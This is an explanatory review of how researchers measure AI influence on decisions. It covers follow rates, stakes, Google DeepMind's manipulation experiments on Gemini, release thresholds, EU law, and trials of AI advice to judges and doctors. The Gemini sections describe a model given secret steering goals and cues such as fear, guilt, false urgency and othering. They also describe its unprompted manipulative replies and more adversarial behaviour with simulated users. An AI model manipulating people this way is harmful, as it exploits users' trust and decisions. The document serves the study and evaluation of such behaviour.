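The e-book experiments compared the persuading chatbot with both a search page and a neutral chatbot, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) used only a neutral AI as its control. Each of the 233 participants had a financial or emotional decision to make and used one of three AI agents: neutral, manipulative, or manipulative with a set of strategies to draw on. Because every participant had an AI, the study can estimate the effect of the manipulative instructions but not the effect of having an AI at all. The sample is also small. Three agents and two kinds of decision make six groups of about 39 people, and the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points.

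### Why a follow rate is not an effect

Researchers sometimes report how many people did what an AI advised. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those people said they had followed its advice. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as substantial influence on behaviour.

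Some people who follow a chatbot's advice would have done the same thing without it. If a chatbot tells a man to see his doctor when he already meant to go, he counts as a follower even though the advice changed nothing. Suppose a chatbot gives each of three pieces of advice to 1,000 people, and a randomly chosen comparison group of the same size gets no advice.

| Advice | Did it after the advice | Did it without the advice | Follow rate | Effect |
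|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for a walk at the weekend | 900 | 860 | 90% | +4 pp |
| See a doctor about a recurring pain | 600 | 350 | 60% | +25 pp |
| Ask for a pay rise | 200 | 50 | 20% | +15 pp |

The advice with the highest follow rate had the smallest effect. A chatbot could reach a follow rate of 100% without changing any decisions if it only told people to do what they were going to do anyway.

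The quiz experiment has real figures that show the same problem. People gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, so Claude appears to be about twice as persuasive when it tells the truth. But people who answered alone already got 70.2% right, and the effects were of similar size in both directions. (With two possible answers, the 88.6% ought to equal the share of correct answers, which the paper gives as 82.4%. The conclusion is the same with either figure.)

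Luettgau and colleagues had a control group chat with the model about their hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed its advice, compared with 75.6% of the treatment group. The difference of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 75.6% alone, but it still doesn't measure how many people acted differently. The control group was following other advice, perhaps to try a new recipe, so its 59.5% doesn't show how many people would have seen a doctor or asked for a pay rise without the model's advice.

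The experiment also randomly varied whether the model had personal information about the user. Having this information raised the follow rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers suggest that the model could fit its advice to people's circumstances, making the advice more useful and easier to carry out. But a model with this information may also be better at recommending what the user already plans to do, which would raise the follow rate while reducing the advice's effect on decisions. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, a hint that some weren't just carrying out existing plans. However, the researchers didn't randomise surprise, and all these figures depend on people accurately reporting their own behaviour.

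Researchers could have the chatbot write advice for every participant, show it to a random half, and ask everyone two weeks later whether they had done what it recommended. Answers from the half who never saw the advice would show how often people would have done the same thing without it. Withholding advice could be unethical if someone had described a dangerous symptom, so the researchers would have to exclude such cases.

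### Small stakes and large decisions

The stakes in all these experiments were low, and in some they were almost nothing. In the fund experiment, the funds differed by |4 − 0.06x| units per period before growth, which is at most 3.1 units for the amounts people could invest. The index multiplied this by about 11 on average, and 400 units were worth £1, so choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9p on average, and about 6p if they invested everything. In the e-book experiments, roughly two thirds of readers preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so the choice can't have mattered much to them.

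Someone with 6p at stake has little reason to check a chatbot's arithmetic, and investors most often sent just one message. With a pension at stake, the same person could read the fee tables, take a week to decide or ask a friend, and any of these could weaken the chatbot's influence. A 15-minute experiment can't capture the effect of a week's thought or a friend's advice.

The first experiment in the petition research randomly varied the bonus from 50p to £4, which offers a small direct test of whether the AI's effect persists when people have more money to give. The AI raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus overall. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, it raised donations by 12p, or about 4% of the average £3 bonus. People with larger bonuses gave more pence but perhaps a slightly smaller share, and the difference could be due to chance. The effect persisted within this range, which is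 somewhat reassuring, but a £4 windfall is far less than a month's salary or the roughly £36 each that AppcoUK's real donors had given.

There are also reasons to expect influence over large decisions, which are often rare and complicated, so people know less about them and depend more on advice. Greubel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which insurance agents on commission recommended strictly dominated policies, and brokers sold dominated securities when they gained from doing so. These cases, which involved human sellers and real products, show that customers don't always check the advice they get, even when they have a good deal to lose.

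Luettgau and colleagues found that over 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice, and worry that users don't become more careful when more is at stake. The finding supports that worry only weakly because it has no baseline. People with a serious problem may be the most likely to act whatever a chatbot says, so the follow rate could stay constant even if the advice has less effect as the stakes rise.

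Small-stakes experiments are most useful for showing that an effect exists and its direction. They are less reliable for estimating its size. The donation experiment, for example, does not imply that an AI could get £210 from someone with £1,000. Even a ranking of persuaders may not hold for other decisions. The strategy that changed opinions most was not the best at getting signatures, and nobody has shown that the best strategy for getting signatures would also be the best for selling mortgages.

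Researchers could ethically test larger decisions by steering people only towards the better option. For example, they could randomly offer some savers a chatbot that promotes the cheaper of two otherwise identical funds, then compare what those savers and the others do with their own money. This would measure the equivalent of the 23.6 percentage point gain in the fund experiment at realistic stakes. It wouldn't measure the equivalent of the 29.3 percentage point loss, because researchers shouldn't use a chatbot to talk savers into a worse pension.

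## Manipulation tests that developers run before release

A developer can measure how well a model manipulates people before deciding whether to release it. Google DeepMind's manipulation study is a detailed example. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, on 10,101 people. They ran nine experiments, one on each of three topics (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). All nine measured how effectively the model manipulated people, and the policy experiments also counted how often it used manipulative language.

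### How the experiments worked

Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and rated it again. In the policy task, they considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance task, they split money between a steady fund and a risky one, as described earlier. In the health task, they compared two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

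The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three arms. In the explicit steering arm, Gemini had a secret goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the risky fund, and was told to use particular manipulative cues. In the non-explicit steering arm, it had the same kind of goal, but its instructions didn't mention the cues and forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Participants in both arms had at least five exchanges with the model. The control group read six flip cards, which also favoured one side, instead of talking to an AI. The two AI arms represent different dangers, since a fraudster might set up a chatbot to manipulate people, while a company might only give its chatbot a sales target without specifying the methods.

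The team measured belief change differently depending on a person's first rating. People who already leaned towards the favoured side, or who chose exactly 50, counted as having a strengthened belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. If the favoured end was 100, someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. People who leaned the other way counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint. If the AI favoured the 0 end, a person it moved from 95 to 55 counted as unmoved, while one who drifted from 51 to 49 counted as a flip. The control group drifts too, so the scoring doesn't bias the comparison, but nobody can convert the results into an average change in points.

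Participants then received two requests, one that cost nothing and one that cost part of a bonus. In the policy task, they could sign an anonymous petition and donate to a non-profit. In the finance task, they could talk to a financial adviser and stake money on their strategy. In the health task, they could consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The non-profits, funds and supplements didn't exist, but participants only learned this at the end.

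### Strong effects in finance, weak ones in health

The published counts give the following shares.

| Task and outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
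| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the finance task, the AI's lead over the cards on beliefs and staking money, reported earlier, holds whether or not the AI was explicitly told to manipulate. In the policy task, both versions of the AI outperformed the cards on beliefs and on the petition, but the difference in donations was not significant. In the health task, the groups differed only in their beliefs. The AI told to manipulate reversed more people's beliefs than the cards did, but the AI without that instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs (50% against 58%, p = 0.041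 after correction for multiple tests).

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made it duller to talk to. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. In the non-explicit arm, they rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5 on average in the health task, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

The health cards were also unusually persuasive. The researchers presented them as focus-group reviews, with headlines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!". The finance cards summarised analysts' opinions, and the policy cards supposedly summarised search results. The team acknowledges that a stronger baseline could partly explain the weak results in health.

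Comparing the results with the baseline changes the order of the three tasks. With explicit steering, 59% of people in the health task strengthened their belief, compared with 49% in finance. But the study's odds ratios against the cards are 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance, because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs. Gemini may have been less persuasive about supplements than about funds, but the difference on this measure could also come from the two sets of cards. The result for flipped beliefs is more robust, since finance comes first both by odds ratio and by raw share.

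### What a slanted baseline can show

The cards argued for one side, so the odds ratios measure Gemini's advantage over slanted text, not its total effect on beliefs. In the finance task, 65% of people flipped after explicit steering and 35% after reading the cards, a difference of 30 percentage points. If 20% would have flipped without reading anything slanted, the AI's total effect would be 45 points. The study had no group that could be used to estimate this baseline. The cards' own effect could be large, since in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a short written message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

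Slanted cards are a reasonable baseline for measuring how much a chatbot adds to what a manipulator could already do with a leaflet. Measuring the chatbot's full effect would require another control group that sees balanced cards or no cards.

The researchers randomly chose which side the cards favoured. If they also randomly chose which side Gemini favoured, they could measure the effect of the AI's aim without new participants. They would compare the final allocations of people whose AI promoted the steady fund with those of people whose AI promoted the risky one. The published tables combine the two groups.

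### Signing a petition for one's own side

The behavioural results have a more serious problem. The petition always matched the participant's final view, so someone who talked with an AI that favoured facial recognition, ended up against it and signed a petition against it was counted the same as someone the AI had persuaded. One table in the paper describes the measure as signing a petition aligned with the model's goal, but the published counts include everyone in each arm.

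Suppose 1,000 people read cards in favour of facial recognition and another 1,000 talk with an AI that favours it. In each group, 500 people end up in favour and 500 against, so the AI was no better than the cards at winning people over. If 34% of the card readers and 40% of the AI group sign, as in the real experiment, then 340 card readers and 400 people in the AI group sign.

| Group | Signatures in favour | Signatures against | Share who signed |
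|---|---|---|---|
| Flip cards | 170 | 170 | 34% |
| AI in favour | 200 | 200 | 40% |

The AI appears to have an effect of 6 percentage points on behaviour, but it has helped the opposing side as much as the side it argued for, so it has led more people to act without influencing which side they choose. The real AI also changed beliefs, so some of the extra signatures probably went to the side it argued for, but the published figures don't show how many.

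The same problem affects the other behavioural measures. Donations went to an organisation that shared the participant's final view, and in the finance task people staked money on whatever strategy they had just chosen. The 10-point rise in staking after explicit steering may mean the conversation made people more confident in their choice, including those who had rejected the AI's advice. In the previous section's petition experiments, by contrast, the AI argued for a fixed petition, so every signature counted towards its goal. Google DeepMind could offer everyone both petitions and count only the signatures for the side the AI or the cards had favoured.

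### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, the team used another language model as a judge to check Gemini's replies for eight cues. These include appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it. Both figures come from the policy experiments because the researchers had validated the judge only on that subject.

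The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. For a small sample of these harder replies, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.05 between the experts and ordinary raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than ordinary raters are. But both figures are near zero, so even people may not agree on what a borderline case of manipulation looks like.

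When Gemini was told only to help simulated users decide, the judge found cues in just 1.9% of its replies, so the 8.8% is unlikely to be mostly false positives. Rates in the simulations were also much higher than in real conversations, reaching 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without it. The researchers attribute this to differences between simulated and real participants, and note that they could let the model behave more adversarially when no real person would read its replies. Either way, a developer that tested only with simulated users would get a poor estimate of how often its model manipulates real ones.

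The policy experiments are weak evidence for the earlier conclusion that more cues don't change more minds. Explicit steering flipped about 3.5 percentage points more people than non-explicit steering, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the extra cues could have had a modest effect. Across the three tasks, the two AI arms differed significantly on three of the 12 outcomes, and explicit steering was more effective each time. All three were belief outcomes in finance or health, where nobody counted the cues.

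The team also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. (The published version corrects an earlier error in filtering the data.) These correlations can't show that fear backfires, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the cues. Gemini may turn to warnings about the consequences of being wrong when someone keeps disagreeing, and such people were already unlikely to change their minds. To find out which cues work, researchers would have to randomly assign which ones the model may use with each person.

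The experiments can't show how long any effect lasts, because participants gave their final answers straight after the conversation. They then watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it. That is good ethical practice, but a later survey of the same people would measure the explanation's effect as well as the AI's.

Akbulut and colleagues also note that their study covers only text and one-to-one conversations, not AI-written propaganda or attempts to use personal information to exploit vulnerable people. It also leaves out settings such as companionship and romance, where a user may trust a chatbot much more than someone testing an investment platform does. The results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so they advise testing a model in the places and subjects where people will use it.

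### From an experiment to a release decision

Google's rules for releasing powerful models include a threshold for manipulation. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company added the manipulation category in September 2025. Under the current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

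A lower alert threshold is supposed to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, which may include safeguards or a revised alert threshold. If a model reaches the critical level, Google requires a safety case before releasing it to the public. A safety case is a documented argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google considers the manipulation risk of a model below the critical level low enough for release. The April 2026 version added lower levels for harm that is significant but less than severe, and these cover weapons and misalignment but not manipulation.

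Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the rule. The test had 610 participants in the UK, far fewer than the later study; 421 talked with an AI and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures but not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reported that the results were not near the alert threshold, concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and approved its release.

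The report doesn't give a value for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it Gemini was. The comparison with the older model is also imprecise. Even if 421 people talked with each model, only about half would have started on the opposite side and so been able to flip. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for the difference between the two flip rates at about 10 percentage points, so Gemini 3 Pro could have been noticeably more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro without the test detecting it. If Google compared only successive models, several such increases could add up unnoticed. The comparison with the cards guards against this as long as the cards stay the same.

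The release test measured donations and petitions, as did the later study's policy task. That study found larger effects in finance, and effects that differed between countries, so the release test, which used British participants and policy questions, probably missed the conditions in which Gemini was most persuasive.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, both with and without instructions to persuade, but this didn't stop the release. Google based its decision mainly on efficacy because the threshold concerns misuse. This reasoning makes sense for fraudsters, who will tell the model to manipulate no matter how often it does so by default. It is less reassuring for ordinary users, because the default rate determines how often they encounter manipulation that nobody asked for.

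The flip-card baseline is better suited to judging whether harm is "additional" than whether a model "substantially" changes beliefs. A footnote in the framework defines "additional" harm as harm compared with a world without generative AI. Flip cards can stand in for that world, although a human swindler might be a tougher comparison. Whether a model "substantially" changes beliefs depends on its total effect, which a comparison with flip cards doesn't measure. Google also doesn't publish a method for converting an experiment's odds ratio into an amount of harm. That would require estimates of how many people would encounter the manipulation, how long the effect would last and how much the changed decisions would harm them.

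### The legal tests

European law also defines harmful manipulation by its results. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. For manipulative techniques, the Act also requires that they lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, so a court would have to consider what the person would have decided without them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

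An experiment can provide evidence that a system changes decisions, but not that it causes significant harm, because researchers are not allowed to inflict such harm on participants. Losing part of a small bonus is not significant harm. The Google DeepMind team gives two further reasons for measuring milder outcomes: it wants to detect kinds of harm that fall short of the legal standard, and small harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

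The team also counts manipulative cues as a harm even when they don't work. If a chatbot tries to frighten a widow into moving her pension and she ignores it, the attempt is a process harm by this definition, though she has not made the kind of harmful decision that Article 5 requires. Cues are also useful because a developer can observe them before release, when the model hasn't yet harmed anyone.

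### What developers test

Google DeepMind (2026) says its experiments with human participants are the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on the subject, including an assessment against the critical level and a section on independent external testing.

Of the developers' tests described so far, only Google's use human participants and a randomised control group and also inform a release decision. Shanghai AI Lab's human test and Anthropic's analysis of chat logs both lacked a control group. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, though it may test for manipulation in other ways.

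Outside researchers mostly test how models behave, and Google's models have done poorly on some of these tests. In *CogManip* (2026), which used an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of four models out of 13 that scored clearly higher for manipulation than the rest. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse. Both results are compatible with Google's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold, because the outside tests measured propensity and Google based its decision mainly on efficacy.

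## Comparing professionals with and without AI advice

Many AI systems give professionals advice without trying to persuade them. A risk score shown to a judge or a probability shown beside an X-ray isn't designed to promote a side, so researchers can't compare it with a version designed to promote the opposite side. They instead study how much the advice changes the decision a judge, doctor or analyst would have made alone, and whether the new decision is better.

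### Parallel and sequential designs

In a parallel design, researchers randomly choose which cases or people get AI advice, then compare the decisions made with and without it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, giving doctors either a language model or only conventional resources. In a sequential design, each person judges a case, sees the advice and judges the case again.

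A sequential design needs fewer people and shows how each decision changed. But it treats the first answer as the counterfactual, and people who look at a case twice may change their minds without any advice. They may also put less effort into a first answer that they know they can revise.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used both designs with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group diagnosed written cases alone, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The other group had the AI from the start. The first group scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, while the second group scored 85%. The first group's gain of 6.8 percentage points is a sequential estimate. The second group's lead of 9.9 points over the first group's unassisted answers is a parallel estimate, because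 it compares two randomly assigned groups.

For the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group's scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI seems to have helped far more often than it did harm. But no doctor reconsidered a case without the AI, so a second look alone could explain some of these changes. The parallel comparison avoids that problem, but it can't show how many decisions got worse.

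When a sequential design uses a chatbot, the person's first answer can also influence the advice. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The AI was probably repeating the diagnoses of some doctors who answered first.

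### Weight of advice

When judgements are numbers, researchers often summarise a sequential experiment with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a credit analyst puts a borrower's risk of default at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and revises her own to 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

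The formula has no term for what the analyst would have decided if she had looked again without the advice. Each row of this table describes a different borrower whose risk she first estimated at 20%.

| AI's estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Second estimate without advice | True effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 0.25 | 20% | +5 points |
| 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 30% | 0 |
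| 22% | 26% | 3 | 26% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | undefined | 30% | −10 points |

In the second row, the analyst notices a missed payment when she rereads the file and would have raised her estimate even without the advice, so the advice gets credit for a change it didn't cause. Regression to the mean can have the same effect when the advice is closer to the average than her first estimate.

In the third row, the advice is so close to her first estimate that a small revision produces a weight of 3. In the last row, the AI agrees with her, so she stops looking and never finds the missed payment. The advice has a large effect there, but the formula can't measure it because it divides by zero.

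Researchers can limit extreme weights by counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1, but this creates a bias. Suppose the advice is 2 points above the first estimate and has no influence, and people are equally likely to move up or down by 4 points. The weights are then 2 and −2, which average 0. Limiting them changes them to 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so people appear to have moved halfway toward the advice.

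A better solution is to ask some participants, chosen at random, to judge twice without seeing any advice. The difference between the two groups' final estimates is the effect of the advice. Researchers should analyse separately the cases where the advice was higher than the first estimate and those where it was lower, or the two effects may cancel out.

### A risk score for bail decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a parallel experiment in a real court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or require a cash deposit (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment, a much simpler system than a chatbot, uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula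 then turns the scores into a recommendation.

The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the assessment. They could calculate its recommendation for every case, whether or not the judge saw it. The following rates for 1,891 first arrests come from counts in the study's 2024 preprint, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it | Difference |
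|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail (679 cases) | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 pp |
| Signature bond (1,212 cases) | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 pp |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 pp |

The assessment seems to have made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, though the second change is within the margin of error. An analyst who looked only at the overall rate of cash bail would miss both changes. The judge's agreement with the recommendation rose 5.6 points, from 69.9% to 75.5%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Seeing the assessment therefore changed at least about one decision in 18. The share could be higher, because some decisions may have moved away from the recommendation and cancelled out others that moved towards it.

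To find out whether the changes were improvements, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime after release on a signature bond. The number of unnecessary cash bail decisions is therefore unknown in both groups, but randomisation lets the researchers calculate the difference between the groups.

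1. The share of people who wouldn't offend after release on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance.
2. The judge either correctly releases each of these people or unnecessarily requires cash bail.
3. If the assessment leads to 10 more correct releases per 1,000 cases, it must also lead to 10 fewer unnecessary bail decisions.
4. The change in the judge's total mistakes is therefore the change in releases followed by an offence, minus the change in correct releases.

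If releases followed by an offence fell from 190 to 180 per 1,000 cases and correct releases rose from 560 to 570, the judge would make 20 fewer mistakes. This holds only if the assessment affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and that changed how they behaved.

By this method, the assessment had no significant effect on the judge's mistakes. Following every recommendation would probably have been worse, because the formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and would have imposed it unnecessarily in more cases than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, so they present these results as an illustration of their method rather than as final.

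The same judge decided cases with and without the assessment, and could have applied what they learned from the assessments to similar people who had none. The control decisions would then also have moved towards the recommendations, hiding part of the effect. The researchers limited their analysis to first arrests to make this less likely.

An earlier analysis of the experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall impact on the judge's decisions. Dyevre's review of research on AI in the courts, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

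Like a follow rate, an agreement rate doesn't measure influence, since the judge's decisions matched about 70% of the recommendations he or she never saw. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lung and found that radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings. They may have found most of those clots without the AI. Radiologists rejected 30% of positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year, perhaps because they came to trust the AI, or because its findings or the mix of cases had changed.

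### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from past patients' chest X-rays. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Hiring enough radiologists to test each one in only one condition would have been too expensive, so the researchers used three designs in which every radiologist worked both with and without the AI.

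| Design | Radiologists | What they did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients | 159 | Read 15 new patients in each of four conditions | Never shows the same radiologist's judgement of one patient with and without AI |
| Same patients after a break | 33 | Read each patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient or the AI's earlier prediction |
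| Same patients in a fixed order | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | The second reading could itself change the answer |

The team checked whether the two-week break stopped the AI predictions radiologists had seen earlier from affecting their later assessments. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so memory doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. The three designs also gave similar results, which is better evidence than a result from any one of them.

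Radiologists' probability estimates were 18.3% closer to the AI's predictions when they had access to the AI. This is roughly equivalent to a weight of advice of 0.18, but it comes mainly from comparing randomised conditions, so it doesn't assume that a radiologist's first answer is what they would have settled on without the AI. The figure measures how far probabilities moved, not the share of diagnoses that changed.

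The change in their assessments didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test. The AI improved radiologists' accuracy when it was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. It also made radiologists less accurate in cases where they would have been confident without it that the disease was absent.

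Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both assessments were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a disease has a 50% probability before the X-ray is examined, and a shadow on the X-ray leads to an estimate of 60% from the radiologist and 70% from the AI. Treating these estimates as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, a probability of 78%, which is too high if both rest on the same shadow.

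A larger weight of advice is not always better, because moving further towards the AI would correct the first error but could make the second more harmful.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In ordinary use, AI advice is wrong mostly in hard cases, so it is difficult to separate the effect of an error from the difficulty of the case. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting errors at random. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

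| Outcome | Original advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 pp (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 pp (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors had no effect on those cases, reasoning scores in the other three fell by about 28 points, twice the overall difference. The errors made diagnoses worse even though the doctors were trained and free to ignore the AI. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

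The trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without any AI, because both groups had it. If they would have scored 70% alone, the flawed advice still raised their scores overall, because its three correct answers helped more than its three wrong ones hurt. The advice lowered their scores if they would have reached 80% without it.

An experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* has the same limitation, since a tool with a different error rate could have a different effect. When 27 radiologists saw a wrong suggestion that supposedly came from an AI, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

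Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to below the baseline without advice. This result doesn't show whether a tool that is right most of the time does more good than harm.

### The disappearing unassisted baseline

All these comparisons need people who work without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. In Everett and colleagues' trial, about 8% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in a similar trial a year earlier. Paskov and colleagues list the control group's easy access to AI among the problems distinctive to trials of language models. A doctor assigned to work without AI can open a chatbot on her phone, which makes the control group more like the treatment group.

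If using AI has the same average effect on everyone who uses it, and merely being assigned to a group has none, then

measured difference = (share using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group) × effect of use

If AI raises scores by 10 points, and 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use it, the trial will find a difference of 6 points. Researchers can divide 6 by 0.6, the difference in usage rates, to recover the 10 points, but only if control participants admit to using AI. Supervised sessions prevent the control group from using AI, but they make the work less realistic.

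Professionals who depend on AI may also refuse to join a trial that could take it away. Suppose 40% of a firm's analysts rely heavily on AI and gain 20 points from it, while the rest gain 5. The average gain is 11 points. If all the heavy users refuse to take part, the trial will measure a gain of only 5 points, even with perfect randomisation.

People can also leave after randomisation. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an online experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, 94% of participants in the group without AI finished, compared with 65% to 83% in the three groups with it. The people who left this experiment were mostly avoiding the extra time and effort of using the AI. Either kind of dropout can make the groups less comparable.

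Even professionals who agree to work without AI may perform worse than they did before they started using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced a tool for finding growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterward.

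The study compared detection before and after the AI tool was introduced, so it can't establish that using AI reduced the doctors' skill. The patients were different in the two periods, and staffing or workload may have changed too. The study had no similar centres without the tool to show whether detection would have fallen anyway. A stronger study would randomly choose which centres get the tool first, then test the doctors at all of them without it.

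If the AI caused the fall, however, every later trial would have to be interpreted differently. Suppose doctors with the tool find adenomas in 25% of patients. A trial run after the tool's introduction would compare this with 22.4% and find a benefit of 2.6 points. But 25% is 3.4 points lower than the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had the tool. The trial would correctly estimate the effect of switching the AI off today, but not the effect of having introduced it.

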